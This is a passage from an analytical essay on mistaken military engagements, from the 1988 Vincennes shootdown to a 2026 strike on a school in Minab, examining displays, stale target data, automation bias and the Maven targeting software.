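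Another operator then attached the label "F-14" to the Airbus on the large screen. The code had appeared only once, but the label stayed. This seems a clear example of a problem of provenance (the record of where a piece of target information came from, how old it is and who last checked it), though the Department of Defense report does not treat it as one. The label "F-14? 1 reply at 06:50" would have fitted within the 24 characters and shown everyone in the room how weak the evidence was.

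Vincennes first gave the Airbus the track number 4474. Another ship, Sides, was tracking it as 4131, and when the two ships' computers matched their tracks over a data link, Vincennes adopted 4131. Three minutes later, the British warship Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. Anyone on Vincennes who then typed in 4474 would have seen the strike aircraft's altitude instead of the Airbus's.

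At least one operator opened track 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but that does not settle whether somebody used the old number, 4474. The recordings can't show whether the captain or his two senior officers did, because investigators were unable to extract the actions at their consoles.

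The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed reports to the senior officers over an internal voice circuit, told them that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. By the end he was reportedly shouting. The airliner actually climbed continuously until the missiles hit it. The circuit is not on the list of those the ship recorded, so the evidence for what he said and when comes from testimony.

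Fogarty offered two explanations. Navy medical experts thought that the coordinator, already sure he was tracking an F-14 on an attack run, unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfilment". Alternatively, the coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or read out only ranges that others took for altitudes. This is plausible because, according to the recorded figures, the aircraft was 12 miles away at about 12,000 feet at 06:54. The two numbers were almost the same, and only the range was falling.

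Errors in crew members' memories made the evidence less reliable. Several recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at or near the time of firing, but the aircraft passed through that altitude on its way down, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

### Did the display fail the crew?

This evidence could mean that the display was at fault. The officers who had to decide could see a false label on the large screen but not the altitude that contradicted it. After visiting a mock-up of the operations room, Crowe recommended more work on fitting the displays to their users. He wanted crucial data on the large screen so that a captain would not have to keep shifting attention between displays, and he suggested showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

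The other reading is that the crew had correct data and rejected it. Time's *Blaming men not machines*, based on leaks before the report came out, blamed overwrought sailors for misreading good radar data. Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone.

The ship's radio warnings support this second reading. Between 06:49 and 06:52, its operators broadcast the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, in line with the recordings. People in the operations room were reading out a climb shortly before others in the room reported a descent. The operator who appears to have given the warnings on the military frequency testified that the aircraft descended between 25 and 20 miles from the ship, although he had broadcast an increase in altitude over that stretch.

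Rogers's principal air-defence adviser had a console in front of him but accepted the reports without checking it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The F-14 label began with a misread machine output, but automation bias poorly describes what he did at the end, because he followed his colleagues when the machine's data were correct.

The two interpretations apply to different people. The coordinator and the adviser had the correct altitude in front of them, so a better large screen might not have helped them much. Rogers relied on their reports while he concentrated on the gunboats. An altitude trend on the large screen would have given him and everyone else facing it a way to notice that the reports were wrong.

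The ship's organisation had also removed a check. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in charge of the air team. The officer beside Rogers also had to talk to headquarters by radio, which Fogarty thought reduced his ability to assess the aircraft independently. Three other people on watch supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe was not sure that they had reached it separately, so their agreement may have added no evidence.

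### Would the right altitude have stopped the attack?

The senior officers who reviewed the same evidence disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. Crowe thought altitude alone was unlikely to have settled the matter, since an aircraft climbing at that height and distance could still have attacked the ship. General George Crist, the head of the regional command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. Recordings can't resolve the disagreement, because it depends on what Rogers would have done with information he didn't have.

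The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, is the closest comparison. Its captain saw the same aircraft climbing through 11,000 feet and judged that it was not a threat, noting that it would not pass close to his ship, that F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and that it was giving off no radar signals. Two of his crew had identified it as an airliner and recalled telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not remember hearing it. But the aircraft was not heading for Sides, and Sides was not firing at gunboats, so one can't attribute the difference to a better display or crew.

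Daily traffic totals overstate how likely a morning departure from Bandar Abbas was to be an airliner. Ten airline flights were due to leave that day, while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day over the previous week. But only Flight 655 was due to leave before 12:40 local time, and F-14s had patrolled in the morning on six of the previous eight days. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable when the track appeared, but the flight was late.

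The aircraft's silence was weak evidence too. Five of the nine warnings went out on a military distress frequency, although crews of arriving ships had been told in a briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The other four went out on the civilian emergency frequency, which Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb. Even a pilot who heard the warnings would have had trouble telling which aircraft they were for.

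Rogers had real reasons not to wait. He had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point at which he had permission to fire. He believed that his missiles became less effective inside ten miles, and Iran's Maverick missiles could reach about 13 miles. Another minute would have brought the aircraft more than six miles closer. But looking at the altitude readout twice would have taken only a few seconds, so the need for speed was a much weaker reason to skip that check.

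The consoles blocked the crew when a step in the firing sequence was wrong or incomplete, but no step required anyone to confirm what the aircraft was doing. The officer in charge of the air team pressed the wrong button five times when prompted to select a weapon. The operator controlling the missiles requested a guidance radar more than 20 times before the system assigned one, because nobody had completed the authorisation.

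Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider changing the large screen to show altitude, and find a way to make the identification console follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted missile exercises to include drones that fly like airliners. Crist ordered a correction to the standing rule that classed every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised to modify the displays and introduce psychological testing for operators. The shootdown gave no measure of how much the announced changes would help, and the Navy's later TADMUS experiments were partly an attempt to measure this.

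### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

In Iraq, Patriot crews trusted incorrect information from their systems, fifteen years after the Vincennes crew had disregarded correct information from theirs. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* recounts a third incident, in which a battery mistakenly tracked another US fighter and the pilot bombed the battery's radar.

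Patriot's main job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but batteries could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. An aircraft was therefore in danger mainly if the software misclassified it as a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that in the two shootdowns the system classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

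A British military board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, explained how the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The software compared each object's flight path with stored criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because they had to cover many types from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The aircraft did not answer the battery's identification query, probably because its transponder had failed. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew had little other information.

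The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The British board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have served as a check on the classification, but it would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile coming straight at them, as the crew believed.

A person authorised that launch, but the control station's design gave them little information for judging the target. MIT Technology Review describes a station that displays the computers' conclusions as icons, so an operator who sees a missile icon has to look for a reason to doubt it. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot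 missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who control engagements had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had faded.

The equipment that should have caught the software's errors also worked poorly. According to the Defense Science Board, the military's encrypted identification system, Mode IV, performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. Data links between Patriot and other air-defence systems were often too poor for crews to compare tracks, and a battery could be "very much alone".

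### How often did the software get it right?

The Defense Science Board also gave a rough count of the times nothing went wrong, which is rare in an inquiry. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight engagements were judged successes and one a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties, which sounds like a very good record.

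But there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If the nine missiles and two aircraft were the only objects Patriot engaged, two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. A crew that knew only this record would have been about 82 per cent sure that the next engagement was against a real missile. That would not have been enough to justify firing in the earlier example, in which attacking the wrong object was nine times as bad as letting a real target go.

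These figures don't count the false missile icons that crews may have recognised and ignored. If crews caught 50 of those, they were doing a good job despite the shootdowns, but if they caught none, they added almost no protection. The denominator is also uncertain, because several batteries could observe one flight many times, and others may never have seen it. The Board put the number of possible observations in the millions. It also acknowledged that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Its full report is classified, and the public summary gives no decision times.

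The Board wanted more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training, and protected corridors for returning aircraft. It accepted that heavy missile attacks would need the automatic design. A crew facing 20 missiles at once can't study each one, which is a serious objection to slowing every engagement down. The Board's recommendation makes more sense as a demand for a system that suits the ratio of friends to enemies in the sky. The U.S. Army said in 2004 that it had already improved Patriot through hardware modifications, software changes and revised tactics, but it did not report whether the rate of false classifications had fallen.

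### Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020

An Iranian missile crew had much less time in January 2020. A few hours after Iran fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq, a Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 just after take-off, killing all 176 people on board.

According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar, so directions on their screen were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be approaching from the south-west. The operator reported it, but his message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the required approval. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

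By that account, comparing the radar's bearing with a known landmark after moving the launcher would have exposed the error, which nobody could have corrected by looking more closely at the screen. This check would have come long before any target appeared, so it would have taken no time during the engagement.

However, this account comes from Iran, whose forces shot down the aircraft, and outsiders could not examine the launcher or question the operator. In 2021, a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but concluded that Iran had not supported its explanation with evidence. The misaligned radar is therefore a plausible cause, but no independent investigator has confirmed it.

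### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was protecting in the Red Sea, and narrowly missed a second. The two aviators ejected and survived. Yemen's Houthi movement had been firing drones and cruise missiles at the ships, and Gettysburg's crew had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The pilot thought the cruiser's missile was heading for a Houthi weapon until it changed course towards him.

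The Navy has a codeword, "Bittersweet", to warn of possible friendly fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that commanders saw what was about to happen too late to use it. The codeword can be quick to say, but someone must first realise that the target is friendly. The article also describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the errors.

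In its public statement, quoted by Janes, the Navy emphasises people, citing too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup means crew members pressing a concern until someone deals with it. On Vincennes, the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the officer who stood up and suggested the aircraft might be an airliner, and the engagement continued.

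The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* reports that the investigators judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also thought that action at several levels could have prevented it. In 1988 the Navy's superiors had called Rogers's decision reasonable. The judgments may differ because of the facts, changed standards, or both, which bears on who answers for such errors.

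Gettysburg carried a later version of the Aegis system used on Vincennes, yet its crew could still mistake a friendly aircraft from the ship's own group, one that belonged in the area, for a missile. Another shootdown 36 years later doesn't prove that the display changes promised after 1988 failed, since it doesn't show how many mistakes better screens prevented in between.

### The cases compared

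| Case | Time available | Missing or misleading information | Chance to abort | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | About 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first warning to his decision | No altitude on the large screen; a false F-14 label; false reports of a descent | 17 seconds from firing key to launch, then 21 seconds of flight; the timeline records no attempt | Officials promised new displays and operator testing |
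| Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | A missile icon for an aircraft; no transponder reply | Delay before launch would probably have changed the classification | Patriot hardware, software and tactics |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not public | A missile classification for an aircraft | Not public | The same Patriot changes |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 10 seconds, by Iran's account | A misaligned radar; no contact with command | The operator fired a second missile less than a minute after the first | Unclear |
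| Gettysburg, 2024 | Minutes | A friendly jet identified as a cruise missile | A warning codeword, recognised as necessary too late | The Navy stressed investment in its people |

More time did not reliably produce a better check in these cases. Among the crews whose available time is firmly established, the Vincennes crew had the most, and its altitude data was correct throughout. The Iranian operator's screen may have been wrong in a way that longer study would not have revealed. Giving every crew another 30 seconds would probably have helped most in the Tornado case, because the aircraft's changing flight path would soon have given the crew tracking it new evidence.

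## Inquiries into mistaken air strikes

Forces usually have more time to check a car or a building before an air strike than to identify an incoming missile. US forces watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before destroying it in 2021, and they had years to notice that a building in the Iranian city of Minab had become a school. Inquiries into such strikes can often establish what information the attackers already had and why it did not reach the people who approved the attack.

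### Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles its target and fires guns from its side, attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. At least 42 people died, according to the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2026).

General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, presented the military's findings that November. The crew had taken off in a hurry without the no-strike list, which included the hospital. During the flight the data link failed, so they could no longer send video or exchange electronic messages with headquarters. Their intended target was an Afghan intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. They had moved away from their normal orbit because of an apparent missile threat, which made their sensors less accurate. As a result, the building's coordinates led them to an open field more than 300 metres from it.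 They then chose the hospital because it was the nearest large building that roughly matched the Afghan troops' description of the target.

When the gunship returned to its normal orbit, its targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept relying on the description of the target. This algorithm aversion was understandable, because the same system had just pointed them to a field. A note on the display that the first reading was unreliable might have helped them see why the two readings differed.

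A minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's entry. The firing began at 2:08 a.m. Médecins Sans Frontières reached a US officer by telephone at 2:20, but staff at headquarters realized the mistake only at 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing. A computer could have compared the coordinates with the list in under a second, but because the data link was down, someone at headquarters would first have had to type them in.

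### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a family's courtyard. The driver worked for an aid organisation. Crootof recounts that the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, announced his findings that November. He attributed the mistake to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The analysts had intelligence about an attacker in a white Corolla. They followed the wrong Corolla for about eight hours and took the driver's stops and the containers he loaded for parts of a plot.

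Long observation can make this error worse. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that a car belongs to an attacker, and then see the driver do ten things that an aid worker would do as often as an attacker. Their estimate should stay at 5 per cent. If they wrongly treat each act as raising the odds by half, they end up about 75 per cent sure. Extra time averages out random errors, but these errors all raised the estimate, so they added up.

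The video also showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss unless someone was looking for one. CNN reported at the time, citing unnamed sources, that the CIA had warned of civilians at the site, but only seconds before the missile hit. Said recommended having someone in the strike room to challenge the team's assumptions. This would add little delay during an eight-hour watch, and it would help most if that person had not already spent the day watching the same video with the same theory in mind.

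### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. President Trump has at times blamed Iran, and in July he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened. The physical evidence supports the preliminary finding. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a US Tomahawk cruise missile. Iran has no Tomahawks.

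The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials. CNN published one main account on 7 July and Bloomberg another in September. These officials may be well informed, but they may also have reasons to blame another agency, their political superiors or a contractor.

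After a significant strike, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, normally review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen reported for CNN in July, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that nobody had ordered this review. One US official told him that the internal investigation was meant to replace it, because the strike needed a thorough inquiry by people outside the agencies involved. Another source said that the military could have done both.

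The number of deaths is also uncertain. The most detailed count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm. AP reports that Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and estimates a total of between 157 and 168. The local prosecutor gives a figure of 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Actualno's Bulgarian article *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*. Amnesty International gives the same two numbers, according to Straight Arrow News, as does the investigative outlet Drop Site News, whose reporter described its findings in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). These identical figures may all come from one list.

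Iranian officials and state media gave higher totals. In March, Iranian officials reported at least 175 dead, a figure that senators repeated in a July letter to the Pentagon (U.S. Senate, 2026). Cohen writes that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, while AP writes that state media reported 168 deaths in total. The figure of 168 may have first been reported as the total and later as the number of children. Airwars's list of names fits the lower total much better.

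Accounts also differ on how many weapons hit. Drop Site reports at least two direct hits on the school, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles striking the compound in quick succession. AP found damage to at least five buildings at the wider site but could not establish how many weapons hit the school. If two or more did, that is some evidence that the planners had chosen the building as a target and that it was not hit by a stray missile.

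### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a base of the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), which recounts CNN's July report, describes an image from December 2025 in which dozens of children are playing in the yard. The images were available to outsiders, so these facts do not depend on unnamed officials.

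The US target records did not reflect the change. People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that the DIA's data labelled the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, then used that data to produce the strike coordinates. The missile therefore seems to have hit the building its planners intended. In terms of Sari's four elements, individuation succeeded but legal characterization failed. The case closely resembles the invented example of the headquarters that had moved out.

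In 2019, at least one analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool that had no connection to the main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. In The Decoder's account, the note concerned changes at the site, but a US official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. Identifying it as a school should have put it on the no-strike list, whereas a note about new walls would have given a reviewer a reason to look again.

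It is not public whether the school was on that list. Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that everyone knew the list was out of date and that staff cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating it. If the list omitted the school, checking the target against it would show no conflict, and the person checking could not tell that the result was wrong.

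NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* says The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school. That would date the imagery to early 2019, but the fence was up by 2016, and NDTV also describes a 2018 image with painted walls and a football pitch. Either the officials' imagery was older than seven years and lacked these signs of a school, or it showed them and nobody recognised what they meant.

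Any such picture would also have been far too old to use in a collateral damage estimate under the Pentagon's 2015 instruction. If a similar age limit still applied in 2026, somebody either used a newer image for the estimate and missed the school again, or broke the rule.

The doctrine's safeguard for doubtful targets was optional vetting by the intelligence agencies. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step for strikes on the first day of a campaign. But the doctrine reserves vetting for targets that already look doubtful, and the record for this building gave no sign of civilian use. The record's age was the only visible reason to doubt it.

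### The warnings about old data

CNN reported on 7 July, citing three people familiar with the decisions, that senior commanders had set aside alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform telling users to re-verify old information (cited in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Two of the three gave "expediency" as the reason and thought the decision had contributed directly to the strike on the school.

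The Pentagon was using two databases. The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. Its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is years late. According to Harici, both indicated when information needed updating. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office had already reported long-standing deficiencies in the system.

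Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, including the data on the base beside the school. Analysts could not update every record before the war began, so they started with mobile targets and sites that threatened US forces, and left fixed sites for later. That order made sense for protecting troops, since a missile launcher's recorded location can be wrong within hours. But it meant that analysts did not update the records most likely to miss a slow change of use, such as a base building turned into a school.

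Harici recounts that a senior officer had to approve each addition to the strike list. But the officer was under pressure to produce a list, and could apparently approve a target before anyone had found recent evidence of military use.

If the warning appeared on most records, it may also have seemed uninformative. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 proposed targets carry an age warning, and three of the 600 are no longer military. A commander who dismisses every warning is right 99.5 per cent of the time but attacks three civilian buildings. The commander would learn from experience to ignore the warnings, because so few of them matter.

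If comparing the old image of each site with a new one took 20 minutes, 20 analysts could have rechecked all 600 sites in one ten-hour day. If each site took four hours, because analysts also had to consult other sources and correct the database by hand, the same team would have needed 12 days. The actual time per site is not public, so outsiders can't say how long re-verification would have delayed the war. But a commander did not have to recheck every site before striking any of them, because the unchecked fixed sites could have waited until the second day or the second week.

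The argument against waiting is that surprise has military value. Officials told Bloomberg that planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and that sites of the Guards' navy, which can threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, were high on the target list. A naval unit that survives the first day may disperse its boats. This is a good reason to strike an active naval headquarters early, but a much weaker reason to strike a building whose current use nobody has confirmed. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets differs from haste in response to an attack, especially in operations "launched by choice".

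### What nobody has said about the screen

"Bypassed" could describe very different acts. An officer might have read a warning about this building and overruled it, or might have approved hundreds of targets at once after hearing that some of the data was old. Several facts about the interface would settle which is closer to the truth, and none of them is public:

- Where the warning appeared. An alert inside MIDB or MARS may not have carried over into the software in which staff ranked and approved targets.
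- What it told the user. "Needs review" conveys much less than "last evidence of military use: 2013".
- Which record it was attached to. The school building may have had its own entry, or it may have been one outline within the entry for the base.
- How many other targets had the same warning, and whether the most outdated ones looked any different.
- What it took to dismiss it, for example a click, a typed reason or a signature, and whether one action could clear a whole batch.
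- Who saw it. Commanders often work from briefings, so a staff officer may have dealt with the warning before the commander saw the list.

If a commander overruled a clear and specific warning, a better display would probably not have prevented the strike, though a block that the commander could not override might have. If the warning was a small icon repeated on hundreds of rows, the designers share more of the fault.

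### A thousand targets and one specialist

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long each target was reviewed, because analysts had compiled many of the targets over years and several people could review different ones at once. Better evidence of time pressure comes from officials who told Bloomberg that the administration ordered an overwhelming assault in late February, which shortened the time for settling the target list.

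Officials also said that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes. According to Zee News, this work included assessing whether each target suited the operation's objectives. Doing this faster saves time but does not verify what a building is now, so a school could still be judged a suitable target. No official has said publicly whether staff spent the saved hours on verification.

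By the time of the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation staff, the people most likely to ask about civilians, by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, adds that officials later refilled a handful of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. No specialist from these teams reviewed the Minab site beforehand, and no rule required such a review.

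The cuts probably removed a real chance to catch the error, although a full team working under the same deadline could still have missed it. The team's specialists map the civilian surroundings of targets, so one who opened a recent image of the site would have had a good chance of noticing the playground. But ten specialists splitting 1,000 targets would have had less than five minutes for each in an eight-hour day, and a single specialist would have had 29 seconds. A team of ten could have checked every fixed site near homes or schools if they had received the list a week or two early.

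### Human error or over-reliance on software

Early speculation blamed AI for choosing the school. In the March Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported that people familiar with the campaign and former military officials rejected this. The Guards' complex was a deliberate target that the US had probably kept on a list for years. Human analysts had failed to notice the changes in the imagery or to record public information about the school, which Reuters had found in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because software can compare images and search far more documents than people can. Officials who spoke to The New York Times that month also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

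In September, more than two dozen current and former officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to NDTV and Hindustan Times. It is unclear why the staff expected this, according to NDTV. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software to be at fault. The company has since added functions for rechecking intelligence.

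These explanations are largely compatible. Semafor's sources explain how the error got into the database, and Bloomberg's explain why nobody caught it before the strike. A person can be wrong to trust software even when it works as its maker promised. If the staff took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the data was current, that was a form of automation bias, even if no algorithm picked the school. NDTV's headline, which attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain", goes further than this evidence supports. According to Zee News, Bloomberg's sources described a series of preventable lapses with no single decisive error.

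Bloomberg's later account deserves somewhat more weight on what happened inside Central Command because Bloomberg spoke to officials involved in the investigation. Semafor and The New York Times published in March, before the investigating officer reportedly submitted an initial report in April, and some of Semafor's sources were describing how targeting normally works. However, the officials Bloomberg spoke to are unnamed, and their statement about over-reliance is a judgement that does not include how many staff relied on the software or what they left undone as a result.

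CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are also hard to reconcile. If the databases warned that the data was old, it is unclear why anyone would wait for Maven to do so. Different people may have been involved, with commanders who saw the alerts and staff who did not. The alerts may instead have stayed behind in the databases when the records went into Maven. In that case, an analyst would have seen an entry with no warning in a modern interface and had some reason to think that the software had checked it. It is also possible that one of the accounts is wrong. The commanders in CNN's account overrode a correct automated warning, so automation bias does not describe their error.

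This kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999, bad data from the CIA led the military to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had assumed that the agency had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread thin. The New York Times noted that both cases involved old data and a failure to double-check it.

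Software can change how many old entries a force acts on before it discovers that some are wrong. If one entry in 500 were as badly wrong as the one for Minab, a force that strikes 50 targets a day would make such a mistake about once every ten days, and might stop to check the remaining entries after the first. A force that strikes 1,000 a day would make about two on the first day, before any damage assessment came back to prompt a check.

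Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told Semafor that staff might become overly reliant on machine outputs. In the Los Angeles Times, as The Decoder recounts, he said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting as a career had withered for two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. By 2017 he could hardly find people to fill targeting posts. If he is right, the military would have had too few trained people to check target lists in 2026 even if the war had been slower.

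### Which errors more time would have caught

Inquiries often recommend more time for review, but this helps only if the reviewer can use the time to find something new. The table groups the main errors by whether that was possible. The entries for Minab depend on the unnamed officials' accounts being accurate.

| Error | Would more time with the same information have helped? | What different information would have exposed it |
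|---|---|---|
| Kunduz: the crew matched a building to a spoken description | Perhaps, since their own system later pointed to another building | The no-strike list on board |
| Kunduz: headquarters did not recognise the hospital's coordinates | Yes, since staff had the list | None needed |
| Kabul: analysts followed the wrong car | Probably not; they had eight hours | Independent evidence of who the driver was |
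| Kabul: nobody noticed the child on the video | Yes, if someone had replayed it looking for civilians | An earlier warning from the CIA |
| Minab: the record still listed a military site | No, because rereading it would have confirmed the mistake | A recent image, or a search for schools nearby |
| Minab: the 2019 note reached nobody | No, for anyone who used only the main database | A link between the two systems |
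| Minab: commanders bypassed the age warning | Only if staff used the time to re-verify the site | Recent evidence of the building's use |

Another hour with the target file would probably have changed nothing at Minab. The Decoder reports that staff had reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody had updated the database. Ten minutes with a current satellite image might have been enough, and the age warning was the only part of the system that could have prompted someone to look at one.

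## Trials and field use of AI targeting software

Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected the Maven Smart System to flag old intelligence before the Minab strike. Whether that expectation was reasonable depends on what Maven shows its users and how it had performed in tests. The Pentagon has demonstrated the software in public and released results from exercises and experiments, mostly about speed. Journalists have also interviewed people who worked with Maven or Israel's Lavender.

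### From a yellow box to a weapon

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to search drone video with software. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project, gives intelligence analysts and strike planners a shared map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, calls the screen "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). White dots on the map carry details such as an object's coordinates and whether it is friend or foe. All US combatant commands now use the system, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

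*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reconstructs the system's workflow from public demonstrations and company documents. According to CSIS, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around each potential target, and a person can then confirm the label. The map reportedly outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue, though any errors or omissions in the underlying list would carry over to the map.

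Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the later steps at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an unofficial transcript with notes on what appeared on the screen, gives this sequence:

1. The user picks a detected vehicle and sends it to a target board. Stanley described the action as "left click, right click, left click", words that Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* also quotes.
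2. The board sorts targets into columns labelled deliberate, dynamic, in execution and complete.
3. The software compares the available aircraft and units and recommends one. The criteria on the screen were how well the missile suits the target, time to target, fuel and munitions.
4. The user selects a match. The top one in the demonstration was 4 minutes and 23 seconds from the target.
5. A damage assessment comes back, in this case "destroyed" with more than 95 per cent confidence or damage (the notes don't make clear which) and no collateral damage.

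Lewis-Kraus counts four mouse clicks from finding a target to destroying it (*Как Project Maven внедрил ИИ в цепочку поражения целей*, the Russian version of a New Yorker review of Manson's book). The number of clicks is a poor measure of care, since an officer might study a target for a week before making the last one. What the user has to look at before the strike matters more.

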